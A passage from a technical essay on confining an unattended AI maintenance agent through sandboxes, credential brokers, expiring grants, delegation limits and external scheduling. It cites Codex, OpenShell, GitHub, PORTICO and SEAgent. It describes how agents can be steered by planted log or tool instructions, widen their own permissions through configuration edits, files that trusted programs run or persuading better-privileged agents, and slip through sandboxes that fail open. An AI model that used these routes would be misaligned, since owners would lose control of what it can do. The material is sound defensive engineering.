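Writing files in the workspace can also do damage outside it. In OpenAI's example, Codex alters the project's copy of Prettier, a code-formatting tool. If the user's editor runs that copy on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox. The same could happen with any file that a confined agent can write and an unconfined program later runs. The maintenance agent's notes are safe in this respect only if every program that opens them treats them as text.

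Codex's defaults come close to the three controls that NVIDIA's Red Team considers mandatory. These are to block network connections except to known destinations, block writes outside the workspace, and block all changes to the agent's configuration files. The Red Team also recommends six further controls:

- block reads outside the workspace;
- sandbox the whole development tool, including its hooks and helper programs;
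- run the sandbox on a separate kernel;
- ask the user to approve each exception every time it occurs;
- keep secrets out of the agent's environment and inject them elsewhere;
- clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets do not build up in them.

OpenAI decided against blocking reads and against a separate machine. Many developers' laptops have setups that would take work to reproduce in a container, and some of their tools must run directly on the laptop. These are good reasons for a coding agent on a laptop, but they barely apply to the maintenance agent, which needs only two folders and three hosts. Its owners can block all other reads and run it in a virtual machine without breaking anything. The Red Team's fallback of asking the user won't work because no user is present, so a request outside the limits should fail.

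The mechanisms behind these limits vary by operating system and change over time. In November 2025, Willison found that Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, Landlock for files and a system-call filter for the network (*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). OpenAI now instructs Linux users to install bubblewrap, which builds sandboxes from namespaces.

### Why the Windows sandbox needed its own accounts

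Windows had no ready-made equivalent, so OpenAI built one, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. He first considered AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox. It provides strong isolation but suits programs whose exact needs are known in advance, and Codex may have to run any tool a developer uses. The needs of a narrow agent such as the maintenance agent are known in advance, so Wiesen's objection would not apply to it. He also rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, because Codex needs to work on the user's own files and because Windows Home does not include it.

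OpenAI's first prototype worked without administrator permissions. It created an artificial identity called `sandbox-write` and ran each command with a restricted token, a Windows object that records what a process may do. Windows allowed a write only if both the user and at least one identity on the token's restricted list could write to the file. The prototype controlled writes well by giving `sandbox-write` access to the workspace and denying it access to the protected folders inside.

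The prototype's network control was much weaker. Changing the Windows firewall generally requires administrator permissions, so the prototype set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address. It also placed fake copies of the remote-login programs where Windows would find them before the real ones. Many ordinary tools then failed to connect, but any program that ignored the variables could open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the control "advisory". Like a rule in a prompt, it works only if the program follows it.

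Even with administrator's permissions, the firewall could not match rules to the artificial identity. A rule for Codex's own program would have missed the Git and Python processes it started, and a rule for the user's account would have blocked the user as well. OpenAI therefore created two local accounts, only one of which the firewall blocks, and Codex runs commands under one or the other. These accounts could not read the user's files by default, so the setup program also had to grant them access to commonly used folders.

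### When a sandbox fails to start

A control fails closed if a fault in it stops the action, and fails open if the action goes ahead unprotected. OpenShell's mandatory Landlock rules, which hide its private files from the agent, fail closed because OpenShell refuses to start if the kernel cannot enforce them. The operator's additional file rules can fail open in the default `best_effort` mode, where OpenShell may skip some of them, start the agent and record a high-severity warning. In `hard_requirement` mode, it refuses to start instead.

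NVIDIA's security guide describes a smaller gap than its field reference does. According to the field reference, OpenShell starts without any file rules on a kernel that lacks Landlock. Even with the smaller gap, a skipped rule could leave the database password readable if the maintenance agent's container also held the web service's configuration files. The mandatory rules would not prevent this, because they protect only OpenShell's private files.

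OpenShell can also let a forbidden request through when nothing has failed. By default, its rules about HTTP methods and paths run in `audit` mode, which logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to `enforce`. For an unattended agent, the owners should make that switch before the first scheduled run.

GitLab's sandbox is a clearer case of failing open. GitLab runs its agents' jobs, which it calls flows, inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. The sandbox needs the runtime's program, `srt`, in the container image and permission to create namespaces. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if either is missing, the flow runs without protection by default. It can then reach any destination its host machine can reach, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log. If the flow finishes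 normally, the person who started it has no reason to read the log.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. An administrator or the owner of a top-level group can turn it on, and individual projects cannot turn it off. But the setting checks only that the job has a command named `srt`. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab says the setting cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. Codex on Linux needs similar care because it uses the first program named `bwrap` on the search path.

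GitLab notes that the setup script runs outside the sandbox with the access tokens of whoever triggered the flow. Someone who can edit the script can therefore run commands with a colleague's credentials. GitLab recommends keeping the script short and requiring a security reviewer to approve any change to it.

GitLab fails open so that work continues when the sandbox cannot start. This can make sense for a developer who is waiting for a result and would notice the warning. If the maintenance agent fails closed, a brief fault means one missed run. During a longer fault, nobody is watching the replicas, so the owners also need an alarm for missed runs. They could add a firewall on the host machine, as GitLab suggests, which would still limit the agent if the sandbox failed to start.

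### Testing the boundary

GitLab tests the sandbox by running a flow that logs what it can reach. This is more reliable than reading the configuration, because the rules for combining an organisation's settings with a project's are easy to misunderstand. GitLab also describes checking a custom image quickly by opening a shell in it and running `srt ls`. If the sandbox can't start, the error message lists the missing programs.

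The maintenance agent's owners could write a similar script and run it under the agent's account, inside the agent's sandbox. The constructed test below includes actions that should succeed, because otherwise a container with a broken network would appear to have perfect network controls.

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read today's web log | Succeeds |
| Read a payments log | Fails |
| Add a line to the agent's notes | Succeeds |
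| Change the manifest | Fails |
| Fetch replica 14's metrics through the proxy | Succeeds |
| Connect to an outside host directly | Fails |
| Start a second program that repeats the forbidden attempts | Fails |

An ordinary script should make these attempts, because the model might decline to make them, and its refusal could look like a working sandbox. The owners should also run the script once outside the sandbox, under an account that may do everything in the table. If reading the payments log fails there too, perhaps because the file's name is wrong, then the same failure inside the sandbox is not evidence that the sandbox blocked the read. A new image, kernel or launcher can change the results, so it makes sense to repeat the test whenever one of them changes.

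### Splitting a program by privilege

Confinement leaves the maintenance agent unable to restart anything. Engineers solved a similar problem in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines. Its server needs administrator permissions to check passwords and start sessions, but it also has to process data from people who have not yet logged in. When a single process did both, a bug in the code that read that data could give an attacker control of the machine.

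*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) splits a login server into two processes. A small monitor keeps the administrator's permissions. The second process has almost no permissions. It handles the network connection and sends the monitor a few fixed kinds of request, such as checking a password. The monitor accepts only requests that are valid at the current stage of the login. An attacker who takes over the second process can still send these requests, but cannot use the monitor's permissions in any other way.

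An agent needs this division even more than OpenSSH did. An attacker has to find a bug in OpenSSH's second process to turn it against its owner, but an agent can follow a planted instruction even when its code works correctly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) describes one way to divide an agent. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents separates the harness from the environment where model-written code runs, which keeps credentials out of that environment. The toolkit also avoids storing the agent's state there, so the run can continue in a new container if one is lost.

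The Windows version of Codex divides its work in a similar way. A setup program uses administrator permissions to create the accounts and firewall rules. The main program keeps the user's ordinary permissions, and a third program, running under a sandbox account, starts each command with a restricted token. OpenAI added the third program because Windows did not reliably let the main program start a restricted process under another account.

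### One write through GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has published an unusually detailed design of this kind. GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs on virtual machines, and GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents as such jobs. In an ordinary Action, all components share one trust domain, so a misled agent could read every credential on the machine. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it has.

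Suppose, as a constructed case, that the maintenance agent ran on this system and wanted to report that replica 14 keeps timing out. It would do so by opening an issue, an entry in the project's public list of problems. Based on the blog post and GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the report would go through these steps:

1. The owners describe the job in a text file and run a compiler. In strict mode, the compiler rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcard domains. It also fixes outside components to exact versions, so that a later change to one cannot slip in. The result is a lock file, which GitHub Actions runs.
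2. Preliminary jobs check that the run is permitted and validate the lock file.
3. The agent starts in a container with read-only permissions. A firewall sends its web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains.
4. The agent calls its model through another proxy, which holds the model's key. It reads existing issues through a gateway, which holds the GitHub token. In public projects, the gateway by default hides content from people outside the project.
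5. The agent calls a tool to open an issue. The tool saves the request in a file, and nothing appears on GitHub yet.
6. When the agent has finished, a program masks any known secrets in the saved files. A second agent then looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first, with instructions focused on security, and it runs in a separate job with no write permissions. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops.
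7. Fixed checks confirm that the owners allowed the agent to open issues and that it has not exceeded their limit. They also remove links to unapproved sites.
8. A final job, which has permission to write issues, creates the issue.

The agent never holds a token that can change the project. If an instruction planted in the logs took control of the agent, the worst it could do through this route is submit a false or annoying issue that passes the checks. Limiting the number of issues helps because GitHub lists flooding a project with pointless issues among the harms that an agent without secrets could still cause.

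The masking in step 6 matches only exact copies of known secrets, so an altered copy would pass. This matters less than in an ordinary Action, because the agent should never have seen the secrets.

The delay in step 5 would suit restarts poorly because the agent finishes before its request takes effect, so it cannot check during the same run whether the replica recovered. Saving requests for later works well for issues and proposed code changes, which people will read afterwards. For restarts, the maintenance agent needs a broker that responds while the agent is still running, which leaves less time for checks.

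GitHub also had to compromise on file access. Coding agents need compilers and other tools from the host machine, and many of them break in a bare container. The blog post describes mounting the host's whole file system as read-only and covering selected folders with empty ones. This keeps the tools working, but any sensitive folder the designers forget to cover stays readable. The maintenance agent's launcher uses the same method for only one folder and leaves out the rest of the host.

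### Credentials that the agent never holds

OpenShell's placeholders rely on the same proxy that applies its network rules. In the constructed manifest, the harness needs a key to call its model at `models.example.com`. The launcher gives it a placeholder, a meaningless string that the harness puts in its request as if it were the key. The proxy decrypts the request as it leaves the sandbox. It can do this because OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox, and programs inside are set up to trust that authority. If the request's host, port and path match those registered for the key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, encrypts the request again and sends it on.

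If a planted instruction causes the agent to send its key elsewhere, the recipient gets only the placeholder. The proxy must read the traffic to replace the placeholder, so it cannot do this on connections that an operator has set to pass through unread. OpenShell rejects such connections to hosts that need a credential unless the operator explicitly allows them.

A placeholder prevents theft of the key but not misuse of it, because the proxy attaches the real key to any request it accepts from the agent. GitHub warns that its model proxy does not distinguish between callers inside the agent's container. A program that the agent downloaded and ran there could therefore use the model at the owners' expense without seeing the key. To limit such misuse, the key should have few permissions and, where the service offers one, a spending limit.

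### How a broker can fail

The restart broker in the constructed example can be very simple:

1. Check that the login belongs to the maintenance agent.
2. Refuse the request unless its path consists of `/replicas/`, a whole number from 1 to 20 and `/restart`.
3. Look up that replica's address in the broker's own table.
4. Restart the replica with a credential that permits nothing else.

The second step catches the mistake in the manifest, where the asterisk also matched a request to restart the database behind replica 14. It also prevents the broker from becoming a confused deputy, because the agent supplies only a number, not an address or a command.

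A valid request can still mislead the broker. If a planted log line convinces the agent that replica 14 has hung, the agent will request a restart in the correct form. The broker could catch many such requests by reading the replica's metrics itself before acting. It should not base its decision on the agent's written explanation, because an attacker may have influenced that text. GitHub's detection job has this weakness because its language model reads the agent's output, which could fool it. GitHub partly compensates with the fixed checks and the final job's limited permissions.

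An overly broad credential can defeat this isolation. If the broker held an administrator's credential, a mistake in the second step could expose every machine the administrator can reach. With a credential that can only restart the 20 replicas, the same mistake could at worst cause unwanted restarts. According to GitHub's documentation, dividing a workflow into stages does not protect against giving a component the wrong permissions. The owners therefore have to set the narrow limit in the system that carries out restarts, not only in the broker's code.

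Moving privileges out of the agent also adds code that has to be correct. GitHub's design relies on three privileged containers, for the firewall, the model proxy and the gateway. The gateway starts other containers through Docker, and control of Docker is usually close to full control of the machine. Since the agent can send requests to the gateway, a serious bug in it might let the agent do far more than any token it was denied would have allowed. OpenShell's proxy is similarly sensitive, because it reads decrypted traffic and handles real keys.

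This extra code is still worth adding when it is much smaller than what it replaces. A four-step broker can fit on a page or two, so its owners can check all of it, but it will grow if they keep adding actions. When the agent needs to do something else, such as clear a full disk, adding a second broker with its own narrow credential is usually safer than expanding the first.

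## Temporary permissions and the ban on self-widening

The manifest lets the maintenance agent request a restart on each of its 96 daily runs, though most runs will find nothing to restart. An attacker could exploit that permission at any hour by planting a log line. The owners could instead leave restarts out of the manifest and, when a replica hangs, issue a grant that covers only that replica and lasts a few minutes. This helps only if the grant does expire and the agent can't create or extend one itself.

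### The rule as a formula

Let C be the set of actions inside the ceiling, M the set that the manifest allows, and G<sub>t</sub> the set covered by all grants that are live at step t. The agent's effective permissions at that step are:

E<sub>t</sub> = C ∩ (M ∪ G<sub>t</sub>)

The ban on self-widening applies whenever no decision from outside the agent comes between one step and the next:

E<sub>t+1</sub> ⊆ E<sub>t</sub>

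In words, the agent can lose permissions as grants expire but can't gain any on its own. The ban holds if only an outside decision can change C or M or add a grant, because G<sub>t</sub> can then only shrink between decisions. A person can make this decision, or a program can by applying rules written in advance, as long as the agent cannot alter the program or forge its answer.

Some agents start sub-agents, whose permissions S<sub>t</sub> should stay within the parent's current permissions E<sub>t</sub> at every step (S<sub>t</sub> ⊆ E<sub>t</sub>). One way to guarantee this is to fix a set D of permissions for the sub-agent's job and compute S<sub>t</sub> = D ∩ E<sub>t</sub> each time the sub-agent acts. If the harness instead copied the parent's permissions once, at the start, the sub-agent would keep any grant that the parent later lost.

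Suppose the owners in the constructed example have removed the restart rule from the manifest. The agent may still read logs and metrics, write notes, call its model and send requests to the broker. The ceiling includes these actions and also restarts of replicas 1 to 20.

| Event | Live grant afterwards | May the agent restart replica 14? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wakes | None | No |
| It asks to restart replica 14 | None | No |
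| The broker confirms that the replica has failed its health checks and issues a grant | One restart of replica 14 within five minutes | Yes |
| The agent uses the grant | None | No |
| The agent repeats the request | None | No |

If the agent asked to restart the database and somebody approved by mistake, the system would record a grant, but the intersection with the ceiling C would remove it. The manifest's own denials don't give this protection. M is what remains after those denials are applied, so a grant could add back the payments folder that the manifest denies. If the owners never want the agent to read that folder, they have to exclude it from the ceiling.

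Grants can also be more dangerous in combination. One approval might let an agent read a customer file, and another, an hour later, might let it contact an outside host. While both are active, the agent can send the file to that host. Whoever decides on a new grant therefore needs to see which others are still active.

### How PORTICO ends a grant

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase to mean a temporary permission that outlasts the reason for it. His system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. It checks each call and controls which tools and files the model can select at each step.

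His running example is a task to add an optional timeout setting to one file, `src/api.py`, and carry it through to another, `src/serialization.py`. It goes as follows:

1. Before the run, the owners write a task contract. It allows work on the API file and its test from the start, and lists the serialization file as something the agent may request. It forbids reading a file of packaging notes, changing the list of dependencies and using the network.
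2. PORTICO compiles the contract into the initial permissions, the rules for issuing grants, the events that end them and the prohibitions that always apply.
3. The model tries to read the packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because no rule could grant this.
4. The model requests the serialization file. A rule matches, so PORTICO issues a grant, but the request itself reads nothing. At the next step the model sees new handles, which are opaque references that each stand for one kind of access to one file. PORTICO keeps the record of what each handle means and which grant it belongs to.
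5. The model reads and edits the file through the handles.
6. The tests pass. PORTICO launched them itself, so it trusts the result and closes the grant before it considers the model's next request. The handles disappear from the model's options.
7. The model sends an old handle again. PORTICO finds that the grant has closed and refuses before anything touches the file.

Nothing the model writes can close or extend a grant. If the model says the subgoal is complete, PORTICO logs the statement as untrusted text. A closed grant can reopen only after a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of another phase of the work. For the maintenance agent, the broker's own health check could close the grant, but the agent's statement that replica 14 has recovered could not.

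An agent can't keep writing after its write permission expires, but anything the model has read, such as a password, stays in its context and perhaps in the agent's notes. Owners should therefore be more reluctant to let an agent read secrets than the permission's short duration might suggest.

Revocation can also fail if a grant closes while an approved action is waiting in a queue, because the action may still take effect. PORTICO's experiments avoid this by handling one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro notes that a system handling several at once must check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect. The restart broker should likewise check the grant just before it restarts the replica, not when the request arrives.

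### What the PORTICO experiments measured

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same points, but never revoked them. Both systems completed all 10 runs of one test without straying outside the task. When the agent tried to read the file again after its reason for access had ended, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts and the comparison system permitted all 10. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes and the comparison system allowed them. Six more cases, in which the model Qwen3-Coder 30B received a planted instruction to reuse its old access, had the same result.

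These scores follow almost directly from the design, since a system that keeps handles valid will accept them. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted writes as a check that PORTICO follows its own protocol, not as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed. They show that the mechanism works, but not how often an agent in ordinary use would try to use an expired permission.

The mechanism's effect on task success was less predictable. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, an agent confined to its initial permissions succeeded in only 21% of runs. With grants, it succeeded in 161 of 185 runs (87%), against 180 (97%) for an agent with a fixed list of allowed tools. The agent with the fixed list went outside the task's scope in about 8% of runs, while the agent under PORTICO never did. In another 42 trials on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 and a system that never revoked grants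 completed all 42. PORTICO's failures arose when a contract closed a grant too early or offered no way to renew it, or when the model didn't request a new one.

All the evidence comes from small, controlled tasks. In the main trial on real projects, even an agent with unrestricted access completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden action, so that trial provides little evidence about security. The guarantees also depend on a correct contract. In the main tests, the same contract supplied both the enforcement and the scoring, so a contract that allowed too much would not have lowered the score. The tests of old handles are more convincing on this point because they used separate answer files that PORTICO never read. The guarantees cover only tool calls that pass through PORTICO, so they don't apply to a script that reaches a file by another route.

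The paper doesn't measure how long a contract takes to write. A coding agent needs one that fits each new task, and that seems to be the main obstacle to using PORTICO more widely.

### Approvals that outlast their purpose

Products for everyday use tend to end approvals less precisely. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, when the code editor's built-in agent makes a request, the user can approve it for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. In OpenShell, an approved network destination stays approved across restarts until somebody destroys the sandbox and creates another. NVIDIA warns that each approval "permanently widens the running sandbox's policy".

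A lingering approval may matter little on a machine used for an afternoon, but the maintenance agent would run nearly 500 times in five days with access that somebody approved for one download on the first day. The simplest remedy is to create a fresh sandbox for every run, so that no approval outlasts the run it was meant for.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent in OpenShell can ask for such an approval without being able to grant it. The feature is off by default. Once an operator enables it, OpenShell responds to a blocked web request with the host, program, method and path involved. The agent can use these details to draft a rule and submit it to an address inside the sandbox. OpenShell stores the draft, and a developer approves or rejects it from outside the sandbox. After an approval, OpenShell loads the new rule and tells the agent, which can then retry the original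 request once. A developer who rejects a draft can give a reason, such as that the rule should cover only one folder, and the agent can submit a narrower draft.

The agent also sends an explanation, but NVIDIA tells developers to approve only if the rule itself matches the access they intend to give. Even an approved rule cannot allow a connection to a private address on the organisation's network unless a developer permits that address separately.

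OpenShell can also draft rules from its records of refused connections. This saves work, but if a planted instruction made an agent try to connect to an attacker's server several times, the developer could be asked to approve a well-formed rule allowing that connection.

### Widening without a grant

The formula tracks what the agent may do, but not what other programs do as a result. An agent can therefore gain power while E<sub>t</sub> stays the same.

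The most obvious way for an agent to widen its own permissions is to edit its configuration. When a run starts, the launcher and harness read the manifest, the list of tools and any commands set to run automatically. An agent that can write to one of these files can give itself more access at the next start, which for the maintenance agent is never more than 15 minutes away.

Other files matter because trusted programs run them later, as with the code formatter in OpenAI's account of the Codex sandbox. Zed warns of similar cases. Some programming languages let a project include code that runs during compilation, and the editor's analysis tools may run it outside the sandbox as soon as it appears. Build files and the settings of Git, the version-control program, can have the same effect. This can happen without any action by the user, since some command prompts run Git every time they appear.

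An agent can also message an agent with broader permissions and ask it to act. The action then happens even though the first agent received no new permission.

The most reliable way to protect configuration files is to ensure that no approval can make them writable. Inside Zed's sandbox, Git's internal files stay unwritable even if the user approves writing everywhere. In the formula's terms, writing to them is outside C. But a list of protected files can miss files that don't exist yet. On Linux, Zed fixes the list when it creates the sandbox, so an agent with access to an ordinary folder could turn that folder into a new Git project whose settings it controls. It is safer to allow writing only where no trusted program looks for code or settings. The maintenance agent writes only to its notes, so this rule doesn't interfere with its work.

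A coding agent edits files that people will later run, so its changes should take effect only after review. Any changes an agent proposes to a manifest should also wait for review. In the constructed example, the agent could submit a new version as plain text to a store that the launcher never reads. A reviewer who accepts it records its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the exact file, and the launcher rejects any manifest with a different hash. Without the hash, the agent or an attacker might alter the text between the approval and the next start.

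Zed faces a similar gap in approvals for file paths. A path is only a name, so an agent with write access to a folder can replace an item inside it with a link to a file elsewhere. The user's approval of one file would then give access to another. On Linux, Zed avoids this by opening the approved file and keeping a reference to that exact object. It cannot guarantee this protection for files on a Windows drive, although its developers could not exploit the weakness in their own tests.

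### Limits on delegation

Kubernetes lets administrators define roles, which are named lists of permissions, and assign them to users or programs. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, someone who may create roles still can't create or assign one that contains a permission they lack. If the maintenance agent could create roles but couldn't delete databases, it couldn't create a role that allows deleting them.

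Administrators can switch off each check by granting a special permission, `escalate` for one and `bind` for the other. An agent should have neither without a strong reason. If it must assign roles, an administrator can restrict `bind` to a few named roles.

Kubernetes compares lists of permissions, so its rule does not catch a listed permission that can be used to gain others. For example, some stored secrets are login credentials for programs, and anyone who reads them can act as those programs. The built-in role for viewing a project's resources therefore excludes secrets. Kubernetes also runs the check only when somebody creates, changes or assigns a role. Taking a permission away from the creator later doesn't remove it from the roles they already made, so Kubernetes does not maintain S<sub>t</sub> ⊆ E<sub>t</sub> over time.

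AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes another approach. An administrator attaches a boundary to a user, who can then do only what both the boundary and the user's ordinary policies allow. If the boundary covers three services and the only ordinary policy allows creating users, the two don't overlap and the user can do nothing.

In the delegation example, an administrator named María wants a colleague, Zhang, to create accounts for new employees. She lets him do so only if he attaches a particular boundary to each account, and she forbids him to edit or remove that boundary. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the account.

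The boundary limits what a new account can do, but the account can still have permissions that Zhang lacks. For example, he can create a user who can read stored files that he can't, and AWS says that María is in effect trusting him with that storage. His permissions also let him reset passwords and create access keys for every user except María. If the company had a second administrator who wasn't on the list of exceptions, Zhang could create a key for that administrator's account and escape the boundary.

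AWS's boundaries have another gap. A policy attached to a resource, such as a stored secret, can grant a user access even if the boundary never mentions that service. An explicit denial in the boundary blocks that access, so anyone using a boundary to limit permissions needs to explicitly deny any action that must never happen.

The Kubernetes rule requires a coordinating agent to hold every permission that any of its helpers needs, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. AWS lets a coordinator create helpers with more permissions than it has. But the coordinator writes its helpers' instructions, so an attacker who controls it can effectively use their permissions too. The Kubernetes rule at least makes this power visible in the coordinator's own permission list. If no coordinator should have that much power, the owners can start the helpers themselves, each from its own reviewed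 manifest.

### Following a request between agents

Neither rule prevents an agent with few permissions from persuading one with more to act for it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulated smart home. A user installs a search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it broadcasts the request to all the other agents, and the agent that controls the lock carries it out. This is a confused deputy problem in which the request is made in ordinary language.

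The SEAgent defence uses mandatory access control, in which every program is subject to a central set of rules that it cannot change. Each tool, agent and reference database carries labels. A tool's labels record, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its action is and whether its output comes from a trusted source. SEAgent also keeps a graph of the current run and adds a link whenever information passes from one agent, tool or database to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths.

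One rule denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between. When the search agent's message reaches the lock agent, the graph contains a path from the search agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call even if the lock agent has accepted the request as genuine.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of attacks that plant instructions in tool results. On AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8% against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from each other. None succeeded against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, SEAgent also stopped every attack, including an added set that planted instructions in reference databases. The added attacks succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm.

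These are strong results for the attacks tested, but they depend on accurate labels and on rules that the researchers wrote for these types of attack. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, so a new kind of attack would pass. The evidence for the defence against persuasion between agents comes from case studies, because the researchers found no large collection of such attacks. Their test with several agents used no labels or rules, so it measured only speed and success at ordinary tasks. A user who receives a warning can also choose to always allow the same pattern, which adds a permanent exception that overrides other rules.

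SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was mixed. In one test, it wrongly blocked only two legitimate tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled untrusted. In another, which included SEAgent's memory component, average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, a drop Ji and colleagues call modest. Accuracy on tasks that needed two tools fell more, from 74.4% to 50.0%.

These rules would suit the maintenance agent poorly. Its logs contain text from visitors, so they should be labelled as untrusted outside material. SEAgent's rule would then block every restart that followed a look at the logs, and the agent's whole job is to read the logs and restart replicas. If the owners labelled the logs as trusted, a visitor could cause a restart by planting a line in them. The owners could instead exempt restarts that the broker has checked against the replica's health, because those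 decisions would not depend on the logs alone.

### What a checker can prove

Ideally, the owners could use a program to check whether their whole set of permissions could ever let the agent obtain one it shouldn't have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might act on, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can add or remove rights, rows and columns when certain rights are already present. The question then becomes whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacks it.

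No algorithm can correctly determine, for every set of access rules, whether a right can leak. The proof builds a set of rules that imitates an arbitrary computer program, so that the right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always correctly predict whether the right leaks could also predict whether any program finishes, which Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

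The result applies to the general case, but restricted systems can be easier to analyze. An algorithm can always find the answer if every command makes only one elementary change. It can also do so if no command creates new rows or columns, because the number of possible tables is then finite, though searching them may take impractically long. The ban on self-widening avoids most of the difficulty by giving the agent no command that adds a right to its own row. The difficulty returns when a trusted program runs a file that the agent wrote, since that program could then do almost anything.

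Lipton and Snyder analysed a more restricted system, the take-grant model, in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977). The model represents users, programs and resources as points in a graph, joined by arrows that carry rights. Someone with the "take" right over another point can copy that point's rights, and someone with the "grant" right over it can give it their own. Anyone can create a new point or give up a right. An algorithm can decide whether a program could obtain a particular right, and its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

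Suppose the maintenance agent may pass permissions to a deployment agent but may not take any from it. The maintenance agent can still gain permissions from the deployment agent through a shared store. It creates the store and gives the deployment agent the right to put permissions there. If the deployment agent puts in its right to change the replicas' configuration, the maintenance agent can take that right out. In general, rights can travel in either direction along a chain of take and grant arrows, whichever way the arrows point, as long as every point on the chain is an active program.

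This requires the deployment agent to cooperate, and the model assumes that everyone will. That assumption is suitable for language models, because a planted instruction may be enough to make them cooperate, though it would be too pessimistic for careful human colleagues. The model does not cover the smart-home attack, in which the lock agent unlocked the door itself and no rights were transferred.

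Current tools check narrower properties of particular policies. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, its Policy Prover can establish that the permissions it models, including access through connected services, stay within an operator's boundary, or find a specific action that exceeds it. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a similar framework, based on the Z3 theorem prover, for policies written in Google's Common Expression Language. Google points out that an AI agent could write a policy that passes every existing test but fails on untested inputs, which a proof can cover.

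Such a checker would help with the maintenance agent's original manifest. If the owners set the boundary as restarts of replicas 1 to 20, a checker that handled the asterisk correctly would flag `/replicas/14/database/restart` as a permitted action outside that boundary. Without a description of the broker, it could not determine whether the broker has a command at that address or what the command would do.

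## Scheduling unattended runs

A manifest that passes every check still doesn't limit how often the agent runs. If the maintenance agent is allowed one restart per run, running it every minute instead of every 15 minutes would raise its daily maximum from 96 restarts to 1,440. The schedule is therefore one of the agent's limits and needs the same protection as the others.

A scheduler, the program that starts runs, can set in advance when a run starts, which agent goes first, how long the run may last, how much it may spend and which version of the manifest it loads. It can't control what the model does during the run. Given the same logs twice, a model may take four steps one time and fifteen the next, and reach different conclusions. Owners should therefore base the time and spending limits on the worst run they could accept.

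### Keeping the clock outside the agent

A hung agent can't stop itself, and a misled one may not stop when it should, so a program outside the agent has to enforce the time limit. systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, can end a service that runs too long. However, a service of type `notify` can keep postponing its own limit by sending messages. This is useful for a program that needs a long time to start, but it would let an agent extend its run indefinitely, so the maintenance agent's owners should choose another type.

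*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of OpenClaw agents by twenty researchers in a live laboratory. OpenClaw's built-in scheduling was unreliable, and tasks often failed to start until a person intervened. A later version fixed part of the problem. The agents could also edit the instruction file that OpenClaw gives them at each wake-up, which gave them control over what their future runs would do.

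### One run from start to finish

The manifest shown earlier limits each run to 300 seconds. Suppose the owners find that slow replies from the model sometimes use up that time, and raise the limit to 600 seconds in a new version. A run at noon in this constructed example then goes as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The timer starts a launcher, an ordinary program with no model in it.
2. **Lock.** The launcher takes a lock that only one run can hold. If another run has it, the launcher records a skipped run and exits.
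3. **Environment.** The launcher creates a new container from a fixed image. Nothing carries over from earlier runs except the agent's notes.
4. **Manifest.** The launcher loads the approved version, checks its hash and records which version it used.
5. **Deadline.** A supervisor outside the container starts a 10-minute clock.
6. **Forced stop.** If the run is still going at 12:10, the supervisor sends a signal that lets the harness close its files. At 12:10:30, the kernel kills every process left in the container.
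7. **Release.** However the run ended, a clean-up program closes its grants, deletes the container and then releases the lock.

The setting for step 5 is easy to get wrong in systemd. Timed tasks often use the `oneshot` service type, which is for programs that do one job and exit. The deadline for these services is set by `TimeoutStartSec`, which is off by default. The more obvious setting, `RuntimeMaxSec`, has no effect on them, so an owner who sets only that one gets no deadline.

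For step 7, systemd can run a clean-up command even if the service failed to start properly. No command can run after a power cut, so each grant also needs its own expiry time. Stopping the run doesn't cancel a request that the broker has already accepted, so a restart in progress will continue.

Loading the manifest once per run makes it easy to tell later which rules applied, but it delays changes. Kubernetes' scheduler documentation, *CronJob*, explains that an edit affects only runs that start after it. To withdraw a permission urgently, the owners also have to stop the current run.

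### Missed, overlapping and repeated starts

Kubernetes CronJobs and systemd timers both schedule tasks, but their documented behaviour differs in ways that matter for an agent.

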